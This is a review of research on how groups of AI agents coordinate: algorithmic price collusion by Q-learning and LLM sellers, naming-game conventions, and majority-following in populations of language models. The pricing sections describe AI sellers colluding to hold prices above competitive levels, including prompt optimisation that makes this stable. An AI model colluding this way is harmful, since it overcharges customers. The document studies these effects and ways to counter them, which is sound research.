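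Under the first rule, the sellers also need compatible starting values to keep a high price. Suppose one program starts with values of 7 for the high price and 3 for the low price, and the other starts with 2 and 4. The second undercuts the first, which earns nothing for nine rounds, until its value for the high price falls below 3. From then on, both charge 6.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared the two rules in a market with 100 possible prices up to 10 and a cost of 2 per unit. The cheaper seller again won all the customers, and the programs again had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Competition would lead to a price of 2.03 or 2.13. They drew the starting values at random between 10 and 20, which is more than any price could earn. Each price therefore earns less than its starting value when first tried, which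 leads the program to try others. They ran each rule 100 times, changing only the starting values.

| What the program updates | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price just charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| All prices, calculated from known demand | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Other prices too, assuming only that higher prices never sell more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

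Programs that updated only their value for the price they had just charged took up to 4,600 periods to settle, always far above the competitive level. They stopped searching once both happened to charge the same price and it earned more than the current value of any alternative, even though many of those values were out of date. A lower price may have earned nothing when last tried because the rival was cheaper still, and its value stayed low although it would now win every customer. When the programs updated their values for all prices, all 100 runs reached the same competitive price after about 105 periods.

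The third rule needs much less information than the second, because the seller has to know only how much it sold. If it charges 6 and sells nothing, it can infer that it would have sold nothing at any higher price either, so it lowers the values it assigns to those prices as well. This inference removed most of the price increase. Asker and colleagues expect the learning rule to matter also for programs that have memory and take future profits into account.

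### Learned punishment or too little exploration

If programs without memory can keep prices high by failing to test the alternatives, the programs in the 2020 study might be doing the same. Abada and Lambin (2020) made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence* after an experiment with programs that ran batteries, buying electricity to store and sell later. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could be the cause, so the outcome did not require sophisticated strategies. In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), they and a co-author found evidence that more sophisticated algorithms might even increase competition.

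Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that both genuine and spurious collusion occur. Collusion is genuine if reward and punishment sustain the high prices, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. Which occurs depends on how much the programs explore and in what way. Calvano and colleagues regard their own earlier result as genuine.

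In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) modelled a market with only two prices, a low competitive one and a high monopoly one, so that they could check all 256 pairs of strategies. They found three strategies that are stable when both sellers use them. The first always charges the low price. The second, grim trigger, charges the high price until either seller charges the low one, and the low price from then on. The third, win-stay-lose-shift, charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price if they didn't.

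The two strategies that include a punishment are stable only when exploration is rare enough, because a rival that often chooses at random does not reliably reward or punish the other seller's choices. With the researchers' settings, the exploration rate must be below about 52 per cent for grim trigger and 29 per cent for win-stay-lose-shift. It fell to these levels after 6,633 and 12,308 periods respectively. Of 1,000 runs, 41 per cent ended with both sellers using win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4 per cent with both using grim trigger and 3.6 per cent with both always charging the low price. In the remaining 53 per cent or so, the sellers' final strategies were not stable in this sense, though their prices could still be high.

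When exploration faded ten times faster, the share of runs ending in one of the two punishing strategies fell from 46 to 16 per cent. It fell to 1 per cent when exploration faded a hundred times faster. Permanent exploration also works against collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which Q-learning programs with enough exploration did not collude. A long exploratory phase gives programs time to discover punishment, but they can keep using it only if they explore little afterwards. Too little exploration can therefore explain high prices without punishment, but more exploration does not always make a market more competitive.

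Den Boer and colleagues also showed that strategies without any punishment can produce the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this in the original market with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and then switched learning off. The average price was about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If both sellers charge that price, the profit gain is about 86 per cent. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, which reproduced the original finding.

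They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by lowering its price, much as it had after a price cut. This is consistent with punishment, since a seller could punish any departure from the agreed prices. But in 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same final price or cycle. These pairs have a single basin of attraction, so prices return after any disturbance. Even pairs of programs with random values returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs.

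Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's most profitable plan against its rival's fixed strategy. On average, that plan would have earned 17.5 per cent more than the seller's actual behaviour. The rival's reaction makes a single price cut unprofitable if the seller then returns to its old strategy, but it does not deter a seller that plans for that reaction. The pricing programs never found the better plan because they had stopped exploring.

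Calvano and colleagues had offered two pieces of evidence against this reading. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd for a system that simply drifts back to rest. However, prices can fall further before recovering even if there is only a single basin. The second piece of evidence is harder to reconcile with this reading. In about half of their sessions, neither seller could improve on its strategy at the prices reached, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the discrepancy to the changes each study tested. As they read it, the earlier study checked one price change at a time, while they allowed a whole new plan. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to show how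 large the gap usually is, but the response to a forced price cut can no longer count as proof of punishment on its own.

High prices can also arise without punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves, for any number of sellers and any finite list of prices, that high prices can persist under certain conditions because the sellers' choices become fixed once experimentation ends. It also gives a minimum probability of this outcome. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies simpler software that estimates demand from past sales and then picks the most profitable price. If this software ignores competitors, it can underestimate how sensitive customers are to price, because a seller loses fewer customers when rivals raise their prices at the same time than when it raises its price alone.

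### How long the learning takes

With moderate settings, the programs in the 2020 study took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is 97 years if sellers change their prices every hour, or about 19 months if they change them every minute. Profits start to rise much earlier, but with a discount factor of 0.95, profit earned 100 periods from now is worth only 0.6 per cent as much as profit earned today. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* therefore concludes that Q-learning finds collusion "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". The sellers would also have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which in practice would suggest an explicit agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* also points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

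Firms could instead train their programs in a simulation before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested how much such training would help by pairing programs from different sessions. The profit gain initially fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, but the programs kept learning and settled at a somewhat lower gain than before in less than a tenth of the original time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired separately trained programs with learning switched off, prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Hanabi agents fail to coordinate in cross-play in the same way, but here the failure benefits customers.

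### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which puts four models in competition, the prompt gives each seller its cost, the range of allowed prices, the number of firms and the goal of maximising long-run profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that such agents avoid Q-learning's long training period and the risk that competitors exploit the program. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) observed two GPT-4o sellers for 300 rounds per run, with a prompt labelled either collusive or competitive. After the same number of rounds, a Q-learning program in the main setting of the 2020 study still picks 99.9 per cent of its prices at random.

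The wording of the prompt can lower prices sharply. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that sellers using GPT-5-mini raised prices by 57 per cent when they all gave weight to future profits. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices to between 1.03 and 1.05. These prices were close to cost and below the competitive level, so the sellers earned less than they would have under ordinary competition. Q-learning programs have no equivalent setting because they do not read instructions.

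The choice of model also affects prices. In the same comparison, sellers using DeepSeek-R1 raised prices by only 22 per cent. When GPT-5-mini sellers optimised only for immediate profit, prices dropped by 29 per cent. Mixing models of different sizes did not prevent high prices and could even support them, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Prompts can also make collusion more durable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used an automatic procedure to improve the sellers' instructions. The resulting agents kept their prices much more stable and coordinated better than agents that learned only from the record of past rounds. Their strategies also carried over to markets not used in the optimisation. A strategy written in words can move to a new market with the prompt, unlike a Q-learning program's coordination,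 which depends on the partner it trained with.

An operator can remove such a strategy just as quickly by rewriting the prompt. But the operator is usually the seller, who profits from the higher price, so customers cannot rely on sellers to add the instruction that worked well against collusion.

### What a marketplace or regulator can change

A marketplace operator, including one whose marketplace is built for AI agents, usually cannot change the sellers' software but does control some of the conditions under which it learns. The evidence so far comes mainly from Q-learning simulations, and it supports some of these controls better than others.

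One thing a marketplace can control is which sellers compete with each other. When Calvano and colleagues let an additional seller enter and leave at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, the profit gain fell below 60 per cent and punishments became milder. Rotating the sellers would break up pairs that have learned to coordinate, but the rematching experiment showed that the effect wears off as the new pairs learn, so the marketplace would have to rotate sellers faster than the new pairs learn to coordinate.

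The effect of allowing more prices is less certain. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 100 while keeping the amount of training fixed, the average price fell from 64 to 24 per cent of the way between the competitive and the monopoly level. But in the 2020 study, programs with 100 prices still achieved a profit gain of 70 per cent. The two studies measured different things and trained their programs differently, so a marketplace could not count on allowing more prices to restore competition.

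Hiding rivals' past prices may not prevent collusion, even though it seems to remove the basis for punishment. Programs without memory earned much less in the 2020 study, but in an experiment recounted by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that programs that saw only their own last price kept colluding when they met new partners. Giving sellers more information may be more promising. If a marketplace told each seller how much it would have sold at other prices, the seller's program could update all its values at once. In experiments by Asker and colleagues, updating this way brought prices down to the competitive level. This would help only if the sellers' programs used the information, and sellers who benefit from high prices have no reason to make them do so.

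A regulator can also act while the programs are still learning. In the battery market, Abada and Lambin found that suitable intervention at this stage, or a requirement that the programs learn in a decentralised way, could lead to socially desirable outcomes. Once learning has ended, Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand copies of suspect pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the industry. The test would have to include all the programs that compete with one another, since a program that keeps prices high with its usual rival may price competitively against an unfamiliar one.

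## Naming games: which word a group of language models settles on

In a naming game, agents only have to agree on a word, and every word is worth the same, so the rules favour no particular outcome. This differs from pricing, where sellers earn more at some prices than at others. If groups still keep choosing the same word, the cause must lie in the agents or in how they affect each other.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, traces the game to a model that he and his colleagues published under the same title in 2006. In that model, a speaker says a word from its own list to a hearer. If the hearer knows the word, both delete every other word from their lists; otherwise, the hearer adds it. After enough meetings, the whole group settles on a single word. In 2015, Centola and Baronchelli paired people who had to give the same name to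 a face. One name took over completely in well-mixed groups, while local names could persist in networks that limited who met whom.

### The rules for language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the game. At each step, the program running the experiment draws two agents at random. Both receive the same list of words, in a freshly shuffled order, and each picks one without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then records the two words and the payoff in its memory, which starts empty and holds its last five interactions.

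No agent sees the group as a whole, and the prompt does not mention a group. It describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asks which word Player 1 should pick to maximise its own points. Nothing in the prompt indicates that Player 2 is usually a different agent each time. The model must give its word before its reason, so that the wording of the reason cannot influence the choice.

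### Consensus and collective bias

In the main experiments, groups of 24 agents, all running the same model, chose from a list of ten letters. The researchers tested three generations of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models reached consensus, and all but Llama 2 did so by population round 15. If a round has as many pairings as agents, as in the follow-up study, each agent had played about 30 games by then. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds, and groups that could choose from the whole alphabet also agreed.

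Groups settled on some letters far more often than others. When the list contained all 26 letters, Llama 3 groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly picked A before they had any experience.

The results are harder to explain when agents choose between only two letters, Q and M. Over thousands of trials, agents with an empty memory picked M between 48.7 and 50.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. This is collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' individual preferences predict.

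The evidence is much stronger for some models and letters than for others. Claude's runs split 26 to 14, and a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least that uneven in about 8 per cent of cases. When Llama 3 chose between F and J, F won 24 of 40 runs, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven in more than a quarter of cases.

### How neutral agents produce a biased group

Flint Ashery and colleagues found where the bias starts by recording what Llama 3.1 chooses after each possible short history. On its second choice, the model repeats its word 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switches to its partner's word 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. Averaged over the four possible histories, it picks M 48.7 per cent of the time.

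By the third choice, Llama 3.1 no longer treats the two letters alike. An agent that said M and heard Q, and then said Q and heard M, picks M next with probability 0.848. If the letters in this history are swapped, a neutral model would pick Q with the same probability, but Llama 3.1 picks it with probability 0.451. After two failures, the agent is therefore more likely to switch to its partner's last letter when that letter is M. Other-Play's random relabelling trains agents to treat such mirrored histories alike, but these models had no such training.

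Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the probability that an agent picks M at its third choice is 56.3 per cent. M therefore appears in more of the later successful interactions, which makes agents still more likely to repeat it. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, behaved similarly. It was initially neutral between two random strings of characters, but after a single interaction it chose one of them with a probability of 63 per cent. Instruction training is therefore not needed to produce the bias.

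Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might be reproducing material about such games from their training data. In *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025), the experimenters argue that such contamination cannot explain the dynamics on its own. A model that recognises the game may well have learned that copying a partner after a mismatch is sensible, but the literature on naming games gives no reason to prefer M to Q. Llama 3 groups also showed collective bias when they had to choose between random strings.

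### How many committed agents overturn a word

A convention that agents reach easily can still be hard to change. To measure how hard, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced committed agents, which always use the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest of the population switch.

| Model | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
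|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Earlier experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 per cent for the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, but no single threshold fits these models. In all three Llama models, M is harder to overturn than Q. In Claude groups, which had shown only a weak preference for M, overturning either letter takes the same number of committed agents.

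Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 groups always choose M from a fresh start. If they begin on Q, a Llama 3.1 group abandons it without any outside push, while a Llama 3 group stays locked in. A single committed agent among 48 is enough to move the Llama 3 group off Q.

The thresholds also depend on how long the experimenters waited. For Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Claude, they counted only groups that switched within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs per condition, with larger groups and a memory of three interactions, which makes them less comparable with the rest. The experiments left the committed agents in place, so they don't show whether a group would return to its old letter if those agents were removed.

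### Individual preferences amplified, created and reversed

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". They used Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For each model and pair, they measured which word an agent with an empty memory preferred, then ran 1,000 groups of 24 agents.

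Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. With "American" and "Mexican", single Llama and GPT agents preferred "Mexican", and groups chose it more often than expected from that preference alone. With "White" and "African", single agents of both models were neutral, but their groups favoured "African". With "straight" and "gay", single agents preferred "straight", but groups mostly settled on "gay". The original naming game, with a fixed preference added to each agent, produces only the first effect. The other two require agents whose preferences change with what they remember.

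Single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT and Llama groups converged on "his". The model therefore affected the outcome separately from the starting preference, and testing only the agents' first choices would have given no reason to expect this difference.

These results provide little evidence about what the models would write about people. The prompt doesn't place the words in a sentence, and a group that agrees on "gay" hasn't expressed an opinion about anyone. Flint and colleagues define the bias as a mismatch between individual and group choices within the game, which they distinguish from a conflict with human values.

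### Replacing the model with a table of probabilities

Running a language model for every choice in a group of thousands would take a great deal of computation. But with two words and a short memory, an agent can face only a limited number of situations. Each interaction has four possible outcomes, because the agent says one of two words and hears one of two. A memory of up to five interactions therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states.

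Flint and colleagues gave the model a prompt for each state and read off its scores for the two words at the point where the answer begins. If the scores are w₁ and w₂, the probability of the first word is

e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. At the temperature of 0.5 used here, a lead of one point in the score gives a word a probability of 88 per cent, compared with 73 per cent at a temperature of 1. The simulation stores all 1,365 probabilities and looks up the relevant one whenever an agent has to choose. According to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London, this allowed group sizes from two agents to a million.

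In the preprint of the same paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked the method using Phi-4, the words "his" and "her", and a memory of three interactions, which has 64 possible states when full. They had the model write 1,000 answers for each state. Each word's share of the answers differed significantly from its stored probability in four states, and about three would be expected to differ by chance. In those four, the word written more often also had the higher stored probability.

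They also compared simulated groups with groups that queried the model at every step, for two word pairs with Phi and one with Llama. The results agreed closely, but each comparison used only 50 runs of the querying groups per group size for Phi and 20 for Llama. The resulting shares have standard errors of up to 7 percentage points for Phi and 11 for Llama, so this second check would detect a large error but could miss a modest one.

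### The mean-field equation

The table of probabilities also makes it possible to calculate what a very large group will do without simulating it. In a mean-field approximation, each agent responds to the population average instead of to particular partners. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The shares then change according to

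dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts the agents that leave state k, since every interaction updates an agent's memory. The double sum counts those that enter it, weighting each pair of states by how often two such agents meet and by the chance that the meeting leads to k. An agent that stays in state k is counted in both terms, so its contributions cancel. If agents in states i and j output the first word with probabilities q_i and q_j, both output it with probability q_i × q_j, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes are calculated in the same way.

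A memory of one interaction gives the simplest example. An agent's last words said and heard are then Q and Q, Q and M, M and Q, or M and M. In the measurements by Flint Ashery and colleagues, Llama 3.1 picked M after these four histories with probabilities 0.003, 0.951, 0.005 and 0.990. If a share m of all choices are M, the shares of agents in the four states become (1 − m)², m(1 − m), m(1 − m) and m². The next share of M is therefore

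0.003(1 − m)² + 0.956m(1 − m) + 0.990m²

The share starts at 0.5, falls to 0.487, then declines slowly until it settles at about 0.06. A very large group with this short memory would therefore end up almost entirely on Q, although all 40 groups with a memory of five settled on M. This result is calculated from a few measured probabilities, and nobody ran the experiment. But it suggests that a designer could change which word wins by changing only the memory length. Flint and colleagues report that amplified, created and reversed preferences also occur with other memory lengths, which is consistent with a different winner at each length.

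A fixed point is a set of shares that the equation leaves unchanged, like the 6 per cent in the example. Full consensus is a fixed point only if an agent that remembers only one word is certain to repeat it. With a memory of five, this condition generally holds almost exactly, and the fixed points are usually the two states in which every memory contains the same single word.

A group stays at a fixed point only if small disturbances die out. One stray choice of the other word remains in two agents' memories for a while and may lead them to stray as well. Roughly speaking, consensus is stable if each stray choice leads to fewer than one further stray choice on average. The exact test uses the largest eigenvalue of the equation near the fixed point, which is the growth rate of the most persistent disturbance. If it is negative, all small disturbances die out.

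In the calculations by Flint and colleagues, three cases occur:

- Both consensus states are stable for "her" and "his" in all four models. Which word wins then depends on which basin of attraction contains the start.
- Only one is stable for Llama with "Black" and "White". Its eigenvalue is −0.195 for "Black" and 0.723 for "White", so a large group leaves consensus on "White" after the slightest disturbance.
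- Neither is stable for Llama with "less" and "more". Large groups never agree and continue to use both words.

The eigenvalues do not predict which word wins when consensus on either word is stable. In GPT groups, disturbances die out faster around "her" (eigenvalue −0.766) than around "his" (−0.615), but groups that start with empty memories converge on "his". The winner depends on where the border between the basins of attraction lies, and an eigenvalue describes only how a group behaves close to a consensus.

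### Why large groups become predictable

Groups of GPT agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten, 98.1 per cent with a hundred and practically 100 per cent with a thousand. Flint and colleagues found the same trend for every model and word pair. Above some group size, every group that reached consensus chose the same word.

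In a small group, the first few matches soon fill most agents' memories, and the group agrees within a few rounds on whichever word got ahead by chance. In a larger group, lucky and unlucky meetings largely cancel out, so no word gains a decisive lead by chance. Small differences in how agents respond to their memories then have time to add up, and they push every run toward the same word.

Suppose a group ends on "African" whenever at least 45 per cent of first choices are "African", and each agent's first choice is a fair coin toss. A group of 24 falls below this threshold in about 27 per cent of runs, and a group of 1,000 in fewer than one run in a thousand. If the threshold is 49 per cent, the same reliability takes around 24,000 agents. The real threshold depends on the agents' entire memories, and chance still affects later choices, but the example shows why the necessary group size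 can vary so much. In the simulations, two Llama agents were enough to make the outcome predictable for "short" and "tall", while Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" remained unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents.

Group size can also determine which word a group favours. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more. Very small groups agree so quickly that the agents' first choices largely decide the result, whereas in larger groups most choices depend on what the agents remember. A developer who tested only single agents or groups of four would have wrongly expected larger groups to favour "straight".

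The starting state can still matter when the outcome is predictable. Runs that begin with empty memories settle on the same word because they all start in the same basin of attraction. According to the mean-field equation, a very large GPT group whose agents remembered only "her" would stay on "her", while the same group with empty memories would end on "his". As groups grow, early chance events lose their influence, but the memories a designer gives the agents at the start can still decide the word.

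### What a designer can change

Of the design choices tested, the model and the word list have the clearest effects. Changing the model changed the group's word from "her" to "his", and including the letter A determined the outcome for Llama 3. Other choices affected the general pattern less. Flint and colleagues still found all three kinds of bias when they changed the temperature or made the reward and penalty equal. In another version, where agents also gave a short reason for each choice and kept it in memory, neutral agents still produced biased groups and the bias still grew with group size. Whether preferences also reverse under these conditions needs further testing.

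The results for large groups cover only two-word choices because the method requires measuring each possible history separately. With ten words and a memory of five interactions, there would be about ten billion histories, far too many to measure. In the earlier experiments, however, consensus and collective bias also appeared with ten letters in groups of 24.

Both studies let any agent meet any other, but in many applications agents would deal mostly with a few regular partners. The experiments with people suggest that such groups could keep several local words. In related work where every agent sees everyone's choice, groups beyond a certain size failed to agree.

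The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and all of them named a word before giving any reason. Newer models that reason at length before they answer might respond differently to the same memories. Each group consisted of copies of a single model. Qwen and GPT groups settled on different words even though their individual preferences were nearly the same, so the results of either study can't be used to predict which word a group containing both models would choose.

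## Majority-following among language models, and whether a group can be turned back

In the naming games, an agent learned about its group from one partner at a time. An agent that can see what all the others currently choose can join the larger side. How strongly agents tend to do this determines whether the group reaches agreement and whether anyone can later move it to the other option.

### The pull of the majority

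*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) measured majority-following in ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half of the agents in a group begin with one option and half with the other. The program then picks one agent at a time at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' current choices and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt doesn't ask for agreement or offer any reward. The agents have no memory, and the list leaves out the agent's own current choice. The options appear as the letters k and z, and the program randomly swaps which letter stands for which option so that a model's bias toward one letter cannot favour either side. Other-Play relabels the colours in Hanabi for the same reason.

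To get the balance of opinion, m, subtract the number of agents on option B from the number on option A and divide by the group size, N. It is 1 when everyone chooses A, 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone chooses B. In a group of 50, a split of 30 to 20 gives m = 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses A closely follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, every choice is a coin toss. If β is 2, an agent joins a majority of 30 to 20 with a probability of 69 per cent, and a majority of 40 to 10 with a probability of 92 per cent. Physicists use the same formula for the atoms of a magnet, which tend to align with one another. It fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

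In groups of 50 agents, all 20 runs with GPT-4 Turbo and all 20 with Claude 3 Opus became unanimous within ten rounds of 50 updates each. None of the runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku did.

### Why unanimity has a size limit

Even in a unanimous group, an agent occasionally picks the other option. Under the formula, the probability of this is 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β), which is 1.8 per cent when β is 2. At that rate, a group of 50 has about one dissenter at any time and is often unanimous, while a group of 1,000 has about 20 and is almost never unanimous. A group of N agents can realistically be unanimous only if N × e^(−2β) is no more than about one, so β must be at least about ½ ln N, which is roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

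For most of the models, β also falls as the group grows and the list gets longer, meaning that the majority's pull weakens. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia estimated that unanimity becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. They measured how long agreement takes in only one group of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, so that estimate is rough. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

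A group above its size limit can still have a large and lasting majority. With β at 2, a group of 1,000 would keep about 98 per cent of its agents on the same option, but never all of them. The majority disappears only when β is below 1, because each lead then tends to produce a smaller one. Lock-in depends on whether the majority lasts, and a few dissenters do not stop it from lasting.

### When the model has a leaning of its own

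Meaningless letters are a special case, since models usually have some preference between real options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most of the pairs were political, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", but a few were harmless, such as "cats" and "dogs". Groups had 50 agents, and each agent again saw everyone else's current opinion before choosing. The probability of choosing A now followed

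P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where h is the model's own leaning. A positive h favours A and has the same effect as extra supporters of A on the list. In a group of 50, h = 0.1 is worth a lead of five agents. If β is 2 and the group is evenly split, an agent with this leaning chooses A 60 per cent of the time.

Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When only 15 agents started with the first option, some runs ended on it and others on the second. When only five did, almost every run ended on the second. The starting split did not change the outcome for "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", where Gemma groups always ended on renewable energy. It also made no difference when Llama 3.1 8B groups chose between the two gender options, so whether the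 starting split matters depends on both the topic and the model.

### The boundary between one outcome and two

The formula for P(m) predicts when the start decides the outcome. A group is in a steady state if its agents' new choices reproduce the present balance on average. The expected balance of new choices is 2P(m) − 1, so the condition is

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

On a graph, the left side is a straight line with slope 1 and the right side is an S-curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the line and the curve cross once, and the group has a single steady state. If β is greater than 1 and h is small, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable, and the middle one separates their basins of attraction.

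Suppose the model favours A. As h increases, the S-curve shifts to the left, and the middle crossing moves towards the stable one on the B side until the two merge. At that moment the curve only touches the line, so its slope there must be 1. The slope of tanh[β(m + h)] at any crossing is β(1 − m²), and setting it to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Solving the steady-state condition for h gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting the two together yields the boundary:

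|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Below this value, the group can settle on either option. Above it, the group ends on the option the model favours from every start.

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A leaning of 0.1 is below this, so the three steady states are m = 0.97, with about 49 of 50 agents on A; m = −0.93, with about 48 on B; and the border at m = −0.20, with 20 on A. A group that begins with far fewer than 20 agents on A will normally end on B, against the model's leaning, while one that begins near 20 can end on either option by chance.

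A leaning of 0.4 is above the boundary. Even if all 50 agents start on B, each one chooses A about 8 per cent of the time when asked, which is enough to start a shift. Each agent that switches to A makes the others more likely to switch, and almost the whole group ends on A.

### How many pairs of opinions are at risk

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for each model and pair. More than 60 per cent of pairs fell below the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To test the prediction, they ran ten groups for each of 20 random pairs on each of the nine models. About 95 per cent of the agents started on the option the model did not favour. Groups stayed on that option when the pair was below the boundary and moved back to the favoured one when it was above.

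These percentages depend on the prompt as well as the model. The researchers introduced the same list in five ways, such as calling it a survey or a group discussion. Agents followed the majority with all five, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary. An operator could therefore add or remove a group's sensitivity to its starting state by rewriting one sentence.

The model's temperature setting had very little effect. Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gave nearly identical curves, and the earlier study found the same between 0.2 and 1.0. In theories of coordination, a group escapes an inferior convention sooner if its members make more mistakes, but raising the temperature within these ranges would not produce many more mistakes. This may be partly because the program renames the agents and reshuffles the list before each choice. The model therefore receives a different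 prompt each time, so its answers can vary even when it picks words with almost no randomness.

Group size had different effects in the two studies. In checks with three of the newer models and groups of 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the leaning h weakened. Larger groups would therefore be at least as easy to trap as groups of 50. In the earlier study, β fell with group size for most models. The studies used different models and different kinds of options, so it is not yet clear which pattern is typical.

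### How many committed agents turn the group

Committed agents can move a group from one stable state to the other by changing what the rest see. Let z be the number of committed agents divided by the number of ordinary ones. If the committed agents all support A, the ordinary agents see an overall balance of

M = (m + z)/(1 + z)

and if they all support B, the plus sign above the line becomes a minus. The steady-state condition is now m = tanh[β(M + h)]. The group tips when the curve again only touches the line, which happens at

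z = β(1 − m²) − 1

With β = 2 and h = 0.1 again, committed supporters of A gradually win over some of the other agents in a group stuck on B. The stable state on the B side disappears when the ordinary agents reach m = −0.667, where the formula gives z = 0.109. These values are consistent, since M is (−0.667 + 0.109)/1.109 = −0.503 and tanh[2 × (−0.503 + 0.1)] is −0.667. In a group of 50, this value of z corresponds to 5.5 agents, so six committed agents are enough to return the group to A.

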